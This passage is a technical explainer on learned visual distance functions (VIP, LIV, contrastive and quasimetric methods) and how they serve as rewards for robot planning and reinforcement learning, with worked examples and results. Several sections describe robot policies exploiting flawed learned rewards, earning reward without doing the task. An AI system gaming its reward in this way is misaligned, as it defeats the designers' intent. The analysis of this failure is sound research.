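Sikchi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a world with two states, where one action switches states and the other stays put. The data contains all four possible transitions. The correct distance between the states is 1, which a symmetric distance can represent, but VIP learned a wrong value while DERAIL learned the right one.

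The transition that starts at the goal and leaves it is probably the cause. VIP's loss rises when a step leads away from the goal, and placing the two states closer together reduces that rise. With the four transitions, a reward of 0 at the goal and a discount of 0.98, the pseudocode's loss is lowest at a distance of about 0.5, half of what it should be. This transition never occurs in VIP's own training, because every sampled stretch of video ends at its goal.

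Sikchi and colleagues also trained both methods on recordings of four simulated walking and running bodies, described by physical state instead of images. VIP's embeddings collapsed on most of them, and its values along a skilled run were noisy. These tests are quite different from kitchen footage, because a hopping body keeps returning to nearly the same posture, so frames far apart in time can be almost identical, and because the training data mixed skilled with mediocre movement. Sikchi and colleagues did not train on Ego4D, but they suspect that VIP does well there because the footage mostly shows people who know what they are doing.

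So the derivation doesn't guarantee that VIP learns optimal values, or even correct ones, from arbitrary recordings. It is better seen as how Ma and colleagues found a useful loss. On clips that run fairly directly from start to end, that loss produces distances that fall frame by frame, and a reward needs little more than that. How much of the footage is like this depends on how the people in it behave.

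### LIV replaces the picture with a sentence

LIV adds a second encoder, ψ, so that a sentence can serve as the goal. ψ turns the sentence l into a list of numbers of the same length as an image embedding. In principle, it is then easy to train two versions of VIP's loss side by side, one that compares frames with the goal image and one that compares them with the caption.

Ma and colleagues show that a small change to the data ties image goals to text goals. Without that change, nothing seems to keep a picture of an open microwave close to the words "open microwave", even if the distance to each falls steadily during a video.

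Take a video that consists of nothing but its final frame g, shown twice. The start, the earlier frame and the later frame are now the same image. Write S(g; l) for the similarity between that image and the caption, which replaces the negative distance. The start term becomes −(1 − γ)S(g; l), and the exponent in the pair term becomes S + 1 − γS, or 1 + (1 − γ)S. The whole loss is then

−log [ e^((1−γ)S(g; l)) / E[ e^((1−γ)S(g′; l)) ] ] + 1

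where the average in the denominator runs over the final frames g′ of different videos. Apart from the added 1, which has no effect on training, this is the contrastive loss behind CLIP. It rewards the network for matching a caption to its own image more closely than to other people's images. Time drops out, as it must, because two identical frames have no order.

CLIP's training is therefore a special case of VIP's in which the videos are static. Repeating the last frame of an ordinary captioned clip produces such a video.

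The final loss keeps VIP's original form for image goals and adds the contrastive part for captions:

L = (1 − γ) E[ −S(o₀; g) ] + log E[ exp( S(o; g) + 1 − γS(o′; g) ) ] − E[ log( e^((1−γ)S(g; l)) / E[ e^((1−γ)S(g′; l)) ] ) ]

LIV compares a caption only with the last frame of its clip. Ma and colleagues dropped the version of VIP's loss that compares the caption with every frame. The order and spacing of the other frames shape the image embeddings, and they affect a sentence's score indirectly, because the sentence's embedding is close to the final image's. Ma and colleagues give the VIP and contrastive parts of the loss equal weight and say this worked in every setting they tried, although their summary of the algorithm also multiplies the contrastive part by 1 − γ, a factor missing from their equation.

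LIV measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, divided by 1 − γ. With VIP's discount of 0.98, this multiplies the cosine by 50. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so LIV's values can't grow without limit, whereas VIP's distances could. The goal's cosine with itself is 1, so if the pair term balanced exactly, the frame just before the goal would have a cosine of 0.96 with it, and the frame 34 steps before the goal would have a cosine close to 0.

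### Ninety thousand pieces of kitchen work

Ma and colleagues started from CLIP's trained weights and continued training on EPIC-KITCHENS. Its 90,000 segments total 20 million frames and have about 20,000 different captions. An average segment has around 220 frames, over three times as many as VIP's clips.

LIV also restricts which frames can serve as goals. VIP uses the last frame of any sampled stretch of video, while LIV always uses the last frame of the captioned segment, because the caption is supposed to describe the outcome there. LIV's goals are therefore outcomes that a person chose to describe, though the exact goal frame still depends on where whoever marked the segment ended it.

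Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2023) score one sample image against three sentences in LIV's public code repository. The image gets 0.115 for "open microwave", −0.015 for "close microwave" and −0.100 for "wipe floor". The gap between opening and closing matters most, because both involve the same objects and differ mainly in the final state. These scores come from a single image, so they are only an illustration.

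Ma and colleagues also adapted LIV to captioned recordings from the simulated kitchen, once with the full loss and once with the contrastive part alone. The contrastive part alone brought the final frame and its caption to almost the same point in the embedding, but the scores of the earlier frames rose and fell unevenly. With the full loss, the scores for both kinds of goal changed almost linearly from start to finish. These scores are averages over the same recordings used for the adaptation, so they show what the VIP part of the loss adds to the embedding but not how well it carries over to new scenes.

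Before any such adaptation, the curves for sentences were bumpier than those for images. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of connecting words to an unfamiliar scene. The loss may also contribute, because training never compares a caption with a frame from the middle of a task.

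## Do the learned values describe what people do or what would be best?

If the people on film always took the shortest route to their goal, behavior values and optimal values would be the same, and it wouldn't matter which an encoder learned. They differ when people could take a quick route but mostly take a slow one.

For example, suppose the goal is an open microwave. In situation J, a person stands in front of the microwave with empty hands. In 80% of the clips, the person takes 8 steps to fetch a bowl and then open the door. In the other 20%, the person opens the door right away, in 2 steps. In situation K, a person stands across the room holding a bowl, and everyone walks over and opens the door in 4 steps.

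With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the behavior value of J is −(0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) = −6.8, and the behavior value of K is −4. The optimal value of J is −2, because anyone at J could open the door in 2 steps, and the optimal value of K is −4.

A robot that only has to open the door should go to J. If it follows the behavior values, it goes to K, which is twice as far from getting the door open. J scores low only because the people who stand there usually do something else first.

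### What contrastive training estimates

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which value a close relative of time-contrastive training learns. Their network receives a situation s, an action a and a possible later situation g. Sometimes g really did follow in the recording, and sometimes it comes from an unrelated moment. Training raises the network's score for real futures and lowers it for random ones, using a logistic loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. The best possible score is

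f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The top of the fraction is how likely g is to follow this situation and action, and the bottom is how common g is overall. If g turns up five times as often among the real futures as among the random ones, the score settles at log 5.

The method picks a real future by moving forward through the recording and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, so near futures are more likely than distant ones. If the discount γ is 0.9 and the door stays open once someone opens it, the chance of picking a moment with the door open is 0.9² = 0.81 on the direct route and 0.9⁸ = 0.43 on the detour. The chance for J as a whole is 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.506, and for K it is 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

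These figures average over what people did at J and K, which is all we can compute from video without action labels. Dividing both by the overall frequency of open microwaves still leaves K higher than J, as it is on behavior values. If a tenth of all frames show an open microwave, J scores log 5.06 = 1.62 and K scores log 6.56 = 1.88.

Eysenbach and colleagues state that their method estimates values only for the policy that collected the data. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that contrastive learning can recover the behavior distance but not the optimal one.

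The estimate also combines people who had different goals. If half the people at J were there to wipe the counter and never touched the microwave, J's figure would fall from 0.506 to 0.253, although the door would be no harder to open. VIP largely avoids this problem because it takes the goal from the same clip as the starting frame, so it mostly counts steps for people who reached the goal.

Behavior values can still help a robot do better than the people it learned from. A robot at J can compare its two possible next situations, one on the direct route with a value of −1 and one on the way to the bowl with a value of −7. It therefore opens the door, which only 20% of people did. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a perfectly trained network, choosing actions by the learned score gives one step of approximate improvement over the recorded policy. Their proof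 requires throwing out some training examples, which they didn't do in their main experiments because it can hurt performance.

A second step of improvement requires new data. If the robot acted on its improved policy and trained again on the results, every recording from J would show the door opening in 2 steps. J's value would rise to −2, and the robot would stop preferring K. A fixed collection of human video allows only the first step, because the behavior it records doesn't change when the robot's policy improves.

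In practice, that one step can be enough. Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. In the two largest mazes, it scored 48.6 and 54.1, against 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, a method that tries to estimate the values of better behavior than was recorded. But IQL was at a disadvantage because it didn't take situations the robot had happened to reach and reuse them as extra goals.

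In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) consider such results an open puzzle. Q-learning, the usual way to estimate optimal values, builds each estimate on other estimates, so its errors accumulate. They say it is unclear whether these errors are larger or smaller than the error from learning the behavior distance instead of the optimal distance.

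### Why TCN has no such exact reading

TCN's triplet loss doesn't record how often things happen. Suppose 80% of the relevant triplets require J to be closer to image A than to image B, and 20% require the opposite. The loss is lowest when the squared distance to B exceeds the squared distance to A by exactly the margin, 0.2. The same gap is optimal for a 60% to 40% split. If all the triplets require J to be closer to A, any gap of 0.2 or more minimizes the loss.

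A logistic loss on the same comparisons would give a difference of log 4 = 1.39 for the first split and log 1.5 = 0.41 for the second. The triplet loss preserves which side has the majority but not the size of that majority, so its distances can't be converted into the chance of reaching a goal.

TCN's positives show the same instant as the anchor or one very close to it, so they aren't randomly chosen futures either. The people on film still influence TCN's distances because they determine which images occur close together in time, but there is no formula for the size of that influence.

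R3M uses a logarithmic loss, so it records proportions, but these describe which of two later frames came sooner. When Ma and colleagues compare TCN with VIP, they also write TCN in a logarithmic form instead of using its original triplet loss.

### What VIP's theory promises

VIP starts from a search for the best policy, with a penalty for acting differently from the people on film, so in theory its values should be better than behavior values. Ma and colleagues make this point when they say that a simpler method cannot learn a value function that outperforms the filmed behavior.

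Their description of VIP's value is less clear. They first call it the discounted number of steps "required" to reach the goal, but then say that training encourages features that predict the discounted time between two frames of a human video. These differ at J, where the door requires 2 steps but most of the clips take 8.

A simplified calculation shows what the theory would give. Leave out discounting and apply the penalty once, at the point where people choose between the two routes. The value of J is then

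log(0.8e⁻⁸ + 0.2e⁻²) = −3.6

The policy behind this value opens the door directly 99% of the time. It takes 2.06 steps on average and incurs a penalty of 1.54 for being more direct than most people. K's value stays at −4 because everyone at K already does the same thing. The theory therefore correctly ranks J above K.

This ranking depends on how heavily the penalty counts. Multiplying the penalty by a weight α changes J's value to

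α log(0.8e^(−8/α) + 0.2e^(−2/α))

| Weight on the penalty | Value of J | Preferred situation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −2.0 | J |
| 1, as in VIP's theory | −3.6 | J |
| 2 | −4.9 | K |
| 9.5 | −6.5 | K |
| Very large | −6.8 | K |

J and K tie when the penalty has a weight of about 1.27. VIP's theoretical value is thus a compromise between optimal and behavior values, and even a correct implementation could rank J below K if the penalty had a somewhat larger weight.

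The contrastive score fits on the same scale. A discount of 0.9 corresponds to a weight of 9.5, because 0.9 equals e^(−1/9.5). Converted into steps, J's contrastive score is −6.5, slightly better than its behavior value of −6.8, because discounting makes quick finishes count a little more. With VIP's discount of 0.98, the score would be −6.7.

### What VIP's loss does instead

The loss that VIP minimizes gives a different answer, because it reverses the sign of the reward and so makes the distance the value for a person who earns a point for every step before the goal. Under the same simplifications as before, J's distance is

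log(0.8e⁸ + 0.2e²) = 7.8

J's value is therefore −7.8 instead of −3.6. K's is still −4, so K ranks higher. J's value is almost the same as if nobody had ever opened the door directly.

The loss has this effect because it treats errors in the two directions very differently. Let D be J's distance to the goal, and suppose the frames after J already have the right distances, 7 on the detour to the bowl and 1 on the direct route. The exponent for a pair of frames starting at J is then 1 + 7 − D on the detour and 1 + 1 − D on the direct route.

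At D = 7.78, the exponentials are about 1.25 and 0.003, and their weighted average is 1, so the pairs that start at J push it away from the goal exactly as hard as the pairs that end at J pull it closer. Nearly all of the push comes from the detour. The loss rises steeply when J is too close to the goal for the slow clips, but hardly changes when J is much too far away for the quick ones.

This result is derived from the loss in VIP's pseudocode, not measured. The calculation also keeps the later frames fixed, but in real training their distances would change too and absorb some of the disagreement between quick and slow clips. The figure of −7.8 therefore shows the direction of the loss's bias, but not where a trained encoder would place J.

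### Each frame has only one next frame

The example so far assumes that the encoder treats J as one situation that occurs in many clips. In actual video, each frame occurs once and has one recorded continuation. If the encoder gives every frame its own point, a picture of J from a detour clip is 8 steps from the goal and one from a direct clip is 2 steps away. The behavior value and the optimal value are then the same, because each frame has no alternative continuations to average or choose between.

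Ma and colleagues assume in their proof that no two different images have the same embedding, and point out that attaching the image itself to its embedding would guarantee this. Strictly applied, the assumption removes the differences between −2, −3.6, −6.8 and −7.8.

A robot, however, needs an encoder that treats an unfamiliar kitchen like the kitchens in the training videos. The more an encoder treats frames from different clips as alike, the more the difference between the kinds of value matters.

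An encoder could also separate the two groups of people at J. A head-mounted camera may already be turning toward the cupboard when someone is about to fetch a bowl. Placing those frames 8 steps from the goal and the others 2 steps away lowers the training loss and accurately predicts what each person does next. A robot whose camera happened to point toward the cupboard would then get a lower score, even though its gripper was just as close to the microwave handle.

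LIV is more likely than VIP to pool different people's clips, because its goals can be captions. Several clips can share a caption such as "open microwave", while a goal image comes from a single clip. In EPIC-KITCHENS, a caption covers about 4.5 segments on average.

During pretraining, LIV compared captions with frames from the middle of a task as well as the last frame, so clips of different people shared exactly the same goal. The final formula for LIV's loss includes only the comparison with the last frame, but the listed training settings show that Ma and colleagues also applied VIP's loss to captions in pretraining because they found that it produced better models. They left this term out when they adapted LIV to new settings.

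### A comparison with plain behavior values

Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder to estimate the behavior value directly. They used a method called least-squares temporal difference (LSTD), which takes the same pairs of neighboring frames as VIP but squares each pair's error instead of putting it in an exponential:

E[ ( r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g) )² ]

If the frames after J again have the right distances, the best distance for J under this loss is the D that minimizes 0.8(8 − D)² + 0.2(2 − D)². That D is 6.8, the same as the behavior value. Ma and colleagues expected the behavior value to make a decent reward because people in the videos are "reasonably goal-directed."

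They trained the LSTD encoder with the same setup as VIP and changed only the loss. They then used each encoder as a reward for trajectory optimization, in which a program tries many candidate action sequences and carries out the one with the best score. The tests took place in the simulated kitchen. In the easier version of each task, the robot arm started close to the object. In the harder version, it started above the edge of the stove in every task and had 100 steps instead of 50.

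In the easier version, LSTD, whose reward is based on how people actually behave, beat all the earlier encoders in the comparison, including R3M and CLIP. In the harder version, it was far less effective than VIP.

The quality of the visual features probably doesn't explain this gap. When Ma and colleagues used the encoders only as vision systems for robots that imitate recorded actions, the robots succeeded 53.6% of the time with VIP and 51.5% with LSTD.

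Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for VIP's advantage. LSTD has no term that pulls the first frame toward the goal, so it may not capture how the beginning of a long task relates to its end. LSTD also can't learn values better than those of the filmed people's behavior. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because VIP both adds the starting term and replaces the square with an exponential.

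The reversed sign makes the second explanation doubtful. In the example of J, VIP's loss is biased further toward the slow route than LSTD's, so its values shouldn't be closer to optimal. Smoothness is a more likely explanation. An arm that starts far from the object needs a distance that keeps falling over a long movement, and VIP's loss concentrates on the pairs where the distance doesn't fall. Ma and colleagues found that VIP's embedding was much smoother than LSTD's.

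### How close to optimal are the people on film?

Ma and colleagues assume that the people in the videos act near-optimally so that they can apply their proof about shortest routes to human video. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that VIP makes no assumption about the quality of the videos. Both statements can be true, because VIP can train on any video and only the proof depends on the assumption.

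Behavior values can rank situations correctly even when people aren't perfect. If fewer than a third of the people at J took the detour, J's behavior value would be above −4 and a robot would correctly prefer it to K. If 10% took it, for example, J's value would be −2.6. The assumption therefore matters most where detours are common or very long.

The clips themselves give some reason for doubt. Ma and colleagues note that 50 consecutive frames from Ego4D may not show a whole task, so the early frames may have nothing to do with reaching the last one. In their own robot recordings, each of which shows one complete task, VIP's distance to the final frame rose at 24.3% of the steps. The share was higher on human video, even though VIP had trained on that kind of video and never on robots.

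One would expect this if the human clips were less direct than the robot ones, but the robot recordings are also visually simpler, which could have the same effect. The comparison doesn't show how often people passed up a shorter route.

### Can optimal distances be learned from ordinary behavior?

Researchers have worked on this problem mostly with recordings of simulated robots. They commonly start by treating optimal values as shortest-path lengths. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) states that the optimal value is the negative of the shortest route's length to the goal if every action has a predictable result, every step has a reward of -1 and there is no discounting. Unlike VIP's distance, this length can depend on the direction of travel.

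Shortest routes also obey the triangle inequality, meaning a direct route is never longer than one through some point in between. A distance that obeys this rule but can differ by direction is called a quasimetric.

*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) uses this rule to find shortest routes. QRL limits the distance between any two consecutive recorded situations to at most one step, then pushes all other situations as far apart as those limits allow.

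Suppose the direct route from J to the open door passes through a situation W, in which a hand is on the handle. J is at most 1 step from W, and W is at most 1 step from the open door, so J is at most 2 steps from the open door. Pushing the situations apart makes the distance exactly 2. The calculation doesn't depend on how many people took that route or require knowing their actions.

QRL maximizes distances while keeping neighbors at most one step apart, which gives the shortest recorded route. VIP's start and pair terms do nearly the reverse. They minimize distances while keeping neighbors at least one step apart, which gives the longest route. J's longest route is 8 steps, which is why the earlier figure was so close to −8.

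VIP's embedding distance also obeys the triangle inequality, because it is an ordinary distance between points. That alone doesn't make the distance optimal. Myers and colleagues point out that every temporal distance obeys the inequality, including one that reflects the behavior in the data.

They also warn that quasimetric methods fail when actions have unpredictable results. If one person got a stuck microwave door open on the first pull by luck, QRL would treat a single pull as a reliable way to open it. Myers and colleagues' method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), starts with a contrastive estimate of the behavior distance and adds enough conditions that only the optimal distance satisfies them all.

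TMD's distance is minus the logarithm of the discounted chance of reaching the goal. At a discount of 0.9, J's behavior distance is −log 0.506 = 0.68 and K's is 0.42. The triangle inequality doesn't shorten J's distance, because only 20% of people go from J to W. The route through W therefore has a length of −log(0.2 × 0.81) = 1.82, which is longer than 0.68.

A condition called action invariance fixes this. It sets the distance from a situation to the same situation with any chosen action to zero, because choosing an action takes no time. J can then be no farther from the goal than J with the action "open the door directly" already chosen. That distance is −log 0.81 = 0.21, so J is closer to the goal than K. Another condition averages over every possible result of an action, so a lucky result counts only in proportion to its probability.

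Myers and colleagues prove that applying these conditions repeatedly leads to the optimal distance, even if the recorded behavior was poor. The proof requires recordings that contain every action in every situation, and the method needs a record of which action was taken.

Human video has no action labels, so a route that people rarely choose can look the same as a route that rarely works. If only 20% of people at J get the door open in 2 steps, the rest may want a bowl first, or everyone may try the door and it sticks 80% of the time. The value of J should be −2 in the first case and about −6.8 in the second. The video may show clues, such as a hand tugging at the handle, but VIP's loss uses only the goal and the order of the frames.

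Missing behavior is a harder problem, because even perfect action labels wouldn't solve it. If nobody on film opened the microwave directly, the shortest recorded route from J would be 8 steps, so even a method that always found the shortest recorded route would give J a value of −8.

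## How do the learned values steer a robot once they are used as rewards?

VIP's reward for a step is the drop in embedding distance to the goal image. If D_t is the distance after t steps, the next step earns D_t − D_(t+1). Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

When the rewards are added up, each distance along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last distances remain. If a robot starts at a distance of 6.0 from the picture of the open microwave and ends at 0.5, it earns 5.5 in total, whether it pulled the door straight open or bumped into the kettle first. It can't collect extra reward by repeatedly opening and closing the door, because closing it cancels the reward from opening it.

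Every plan starts from the same image, so its total reward depends only on where it ends. The goal image is at distance 0 from itself under any encoder, even an untrained one. A robot that could compare all possible episodes would therefore pick one that ends at the goal, or at an image that the encoder represents identically. The misleading values that people's detours had given some situations along the way wouldn't affect its choice.

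No robot can compare all possible episodes. Depending on the method, it plans a few steps ahead, discounts later rewards or learns from single steps. In each case, the distances along the way again affect what the robot does.

### Planning twelve steps ahead

In trajectory optimization, the planner adds up the rewards for each candidate sequence of actions. The robot takes one step based on the sequences that scored best, and the planner starts over. Ma and colleagues used 32 sequences of 12 actions at each step. Because the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, the ranking of sequences depends only on the distance to the goal at each one's last image.

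That image often shows a situation well short of the finished task, so the values of intermediate situations matter. In the earlier example, situation J is two steps from an open microwave but has a behavior distance of 6.8, because most people there fetched a bowl first. Situation K is four steps from an open microwave and has a behavior distance of 4. A robot one step from both goes to K if it plans only one step ahead. Planning further ahead reduces the effect of the filmed detours. If the robot plans three steps ahead, it finds a sequence that passes through J and ends with the door open, at distance 0, so it goes to J.

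A short horizon is also a problem when the robot has to back away before it can make progress. Liang and colleagues note that when progress is measured by distance to a goal image, retreating to get a better grip can count as losing progress. The planner accepts the retreat only if it leaves the robot closer to the goal within twelve steps than staying put would.

Ma and colleagues ran the planner on the 12 tasks in the simulated kitchen, from three camera positions and with three random seeds, for a total of 108 runs. The goal image for each task was the last frame of a robot demonstration. The planner tried out its action sequences in the simulator itself, so its predictions were exact. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the reward, but a real robot would also need a way to predict the results of its actions.

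With VIP's reward, the robot solved about 30% of the tasks. VIP was also the only encoder whose reward produced more than trivial progress in the harder version, where the arm starts farther from the object. Measurements of the scene showed that the planner moved both the robot and the object closer to their positions in the goal image. With several other encoders, the robot moved farther from its target position on average.

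Ma and colleagues then let the planner try more sequences at each step. With VIP, the success rate rose steadily to 44%, but with R3M and with a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs, more search often made the robot do worse.

This can happen when the distance is low in places where the task isn't done. A planner that tries many sequences finds such a place more reliably and keeps the arm there, while the random movements of one that tries few may carry the arm past it. VIP's improvement suggests that images with a lower distance to the goal usually did show more progress, at least over twelve steps, although more than half of the runs still failed.

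CriticHack, a later study that Liang and colleagues describe, found that training a policy against a fixed learned reward can raise both its success rate and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

The human footage alone doesn't explain VIP's lead. Ma and colleagues also tested two encoders trained on Ego4D with methods designed for single images. MoCo learns to recognize altered copies of the same image, while a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Both produced poor rewards. The masked autoencoder improved with more search but stayed far below VIP.

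VIP's rewards agreed closely with the hand-made ones on the routes this planner took, with an R² as high as 0.95. The agreement was strongest on the runs that solved the task, where any sensible reward should rise. It is weaker evidence about VIP's rewards for images from failed attempts, where the planner most needs guidance.

### Learning by trial and error

In online reinforcement learning, the robot improves its policy by practicing, and the learning algorithm usually discounts later rewards. The distances along the way then no longer cancel completely. With a discount of γ, the total is

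D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) D_T

The robot now loses a little reward at each step where its image is far from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for each step is at most a hundredth of that distance.

For the robot one step from J and K, the route through J has distances of 6.8, 1 and 0, and the route through K has distances of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. At a discount of 0.99, the deductions are 0.078 for J and 0.099 for K, so the shorter route through J is better despite J's misleading distance. At a discount of 0.5, the deductions are 3.65 and 3.06, so the route through K is better. The two routes tie at a discount of about 0.71. A discount close to 1 therefore works like a long planning horizon, but at 0.99 the deductions differ by only 0.02, and the robot may need many attempts to detect the difference.

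Ma and colleagues say that their reward "preserves the optimal policy". To show this, they split it into two parts:

D_t − D_(t+1) = −(1 − γ)D_(t+1) + (D_t − γD_(t+1))

The second part is standard potential-based shaping, the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. In the discounted sum over an episode, everything cancels except the terms for the first and last states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term to any reward does not change which policy is best.

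Here the shaping term preserves the best policy for the first part of the reward, which rewards the robot for keeping its camera image close to the goal image. If the encoder's output changes a lot when the arm moves but barely changes when the microwave door does, the best policy for that first part is to hold the arm where it is in the goal image, whether or not the door is open. The shaping term preserves that policy too. To make the guarantee cover the real task, an engineer would have to add the shaping term to a reward for the task itself, such as 1 for an open door.

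Ma and colleagues tested online learning in the same kitchen with natural policy gradient, a method that repeatedly shifts the policy toward actions that earned more reward. The robot practiced for 500,000 steps in the easier version and a million in the harder one. Each amounted to 10,000 attempts, whereas TCN's real arm had learned to pour in 100.

With VIP's dense reward, the robot succeeded about 40% of the time. The sparse reward failed on every task, even when the policy used VIP's encoder to process images, so the dense reward was essential. The 40% figure somewhat overstates performance because it uses each policy's best test result so far, even if the policy later got worse.

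VIP again did much better than the other encoders, but each encoder in this test supplied both the reward and the policy's view of the kitchen, so an advantage in either role could have produced the gap. VIP's lead over R3M probably came from the reward, because R3M did slightly better than VIP, at 55.9%, in the imitation test that used the encoders only for vision.

### Weighting single steps on a real arm

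For a real robot, Ma and colleagues used reward-weighted regression, which needs neither a simulator nor thousands of attempts. Ordinary imitation trains a policy π to make every recorded action more likely, and gives all of them the same weight. Reward-weighted regression minimizes

−E[ e^(τR) log π(a | o) ]

where a is the recorded action, o is the image at that moment, R is VIP's reward for the step, and τ is a setting that controls how much the reward matters. With τ at 1, a step that reduces the distance by 0.3 gets a weight of 1.35, and one that increases it by 0.3 gets 0.74. With τ at 0.1, the weights are 1.03 and 0.97, so the method is almost the same as ordinary imitation unless the distances change by much more than that. VIP's loss doesn't fix the scale of its distances, so users have to find a suitable τ by experiment. Ma and colleagues used 0.1 for three of their tasks and 1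 for the fourth, where it worked better.

The rewards don't cancel here because the method never adds them up over an episode. If the robot has to let go of a towel and move back before gripping it properly, the backward step gets a low weight, even if the next few steps more than make up for it.

A person recorded about 20 short demonstrations of each task by guiding the arm. For the drawer task, Ma and colleagues made learning harder by using 10 successful demonstrations and 20 failures. The goal was the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames, as in XIRL. The team tested each policy ten times per task, with the objects in varying positions.

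| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, unweighted | R3M, weighted | R3M, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The two VIP policies used the same encoder and the same recordings, so the difference between them comes from the weighting. Weighting raised successes from 13 to 34 out of 40 attempts. Each task had only ten attempts, so the bottle result, 9 successes with weighting and 5 without, could be luck. The towel result, 9 with weighting and 2 without, is much harder to explain that way.

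Two thirds of the recordings in the drawer task were failures, and ordinary imitation copies failures as readily as successes. A reward can help a lot there just by giving the failures less weight, which may be why R3M's reward also worked so well on this task. In the other three tasks, all the demonstrations succeeded, so VIP's reward had to pick out the important moments within them, such as gripping the edge of the towel.

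The melon and towel tasks reveal little about R3M's reward, because the policy that used R3M without weighting failed every time. The problem may have been in how R3M represented the scene. Ma and colleagues also warn against comparing R3M's results across the two papers. They used one camera position for all tasks, whereas the R3M team chose a different one for each.

They also trained VIP from scratch on each task's recordings, without any human video. Those policies failed every attempt, and the robot's safety system almost always had to stop them. Twenty recordings were evidently too few to train the encoder, so this setup needed the human video.

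When a VIP-weighted policy missed the edge of the towel or left the drawer ajar, it sometimes tried again and finished the task. Ma and colleagues didn't see this with R3M's reward.

Reward-weighted regression tolerates a flawed reward relatively well because the reward only changes how much each recorded action counts, and the policy still learns only from actions that a person demonstrated. A planner or an online learner can try new movements and will find any that earn reward without doing the task. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward needs to be more accurate the harder a system optimizes it. The results on the real arm therefore don't show that the same reward would be safe to use for unrestricted practice.

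### What smoothness measures

Ma and colleagues attribute VIP's success to the smoothness of its distances, which they measure by how rarely the distance to the last frame rises. In their recordings of the real robot, it rose at 24.3% of the steps with VIP, 32.3% with R3M, and between 36.6% (ResNet) and 43.8% (CLIP) with the other encoders.

The size of the rises also matters, because a planner can get past a small one within twelve steps but a large one may stop it. After scaling the rewards to compare the encoders, Ma and colleagues found that VIP gave about 20% more small positive rewards than R3M and almost none of the extreme rewards that R3M gave. The smoothness had therefore carried over from human video to robots.

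Smoothness makes a reward easier to follow, but it doesn't make the reward correct, since a distance that tracked only elapsed time would be perfectly smooth. Measuring smoothness can also penalize a correct reward. If a robot drops the towel halfway through a fold, the distance should rise, but an encoder whose distance does rise gets a worse score than one whose distance doesn't.

The videos are also a limitation because they show a robot doing a task under human guidance, while a robot that is still learning mostly produces images of its own failed attempts. The learned distance to the goal can fall evenly along the demonstrated route and still be badly wrong just off that route.

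More recent tests of robot reward models check for this problem. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 35 tasks, using recordings that include mistakes and both failed and successful corrections. Some models tracked forward progress well but responded poorly when the robot undid its progress. *ViVa* (2026), which presents a model that uses video generation to help estimate values, reports that a higher overall correlation with progress doesn't necessarily mean better values. It therefore also measures how the value changes in response to individual events, such as mistakes.

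### Comparisons since 2022

Two later studies compared VIP's reward in simulation with methods developed after 2022. Verghese and Atkeson used the released VIP encoder, trained on human video, in the same simulated kitchen. Their robot started with a policy learned from 20 demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to add small corrections to it over 300,000 steps.

A study that proposed a motion-based reward compared it with VIP's reward and a hand-made one. VIP's reward did about as well as the other two at opening a cabinet, but clearly worse at opening a microwave. Plots of the rewards along 50 successful demonstrations showed that VIP's was biased in certain situations, which, according to the study, led the robot into local minima and slowed its learning. More practice appears to make up for some of this, since VIP's reward made the policies worse on real hardware, where they had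 only about 15,000 steps.

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared VIP with several other rewards on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They retrained VIP on videos of a scripted robot, 100 per task, so their results are about VIP's training method, not what it learns from people.

Their own method predicts how far apart two frames are in time, as a fraction of the whole video. It trains on pairs in both orders, so the correct prediction for a backward pair is negative. The reward for a step is the prediction for the frames before and after it. Unlike VIP's rewards, these don't have to cancel when the robot goes somewhere and comes back, although training on both orders brings them closer to cancelling.

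TimeRewarder learned nine of the ten tasks almost perfectly within 200,000 steps of practice. VIP did worse on every task with both network designs the team tried. This may be partly because VIP's loss has no lower limit, which Liu, Wen and colleagues say makes it hard to optimize reliably.

Their examples also show how VIP's values go wrong on failed attempts. In one, the robot made the motion of opening a window in midair without touching the handle. The images looked enough like a successful attempt that VIP's score rose anyway, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the robot moved the window. In another, the robot gripped a basketball but never lifted it, and VIP gave no credit for the grip. The team picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

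All the learned rewards in the main comparison were combined with a bonus for completing the task, set at ten times the largest dense reward from the first 100 attempts. When Liu and colleagues removed the bonus in the TimeRewarder experiments, the robots completed no tasks within 200,000 steps, though they had begun to make progress. VIP reached its 40% in 2022 without a bonus, but the robot had 2.5 to 5 times as many practice steps, and the tasks were different.

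## How does the pace of the people filmed enter the reward?

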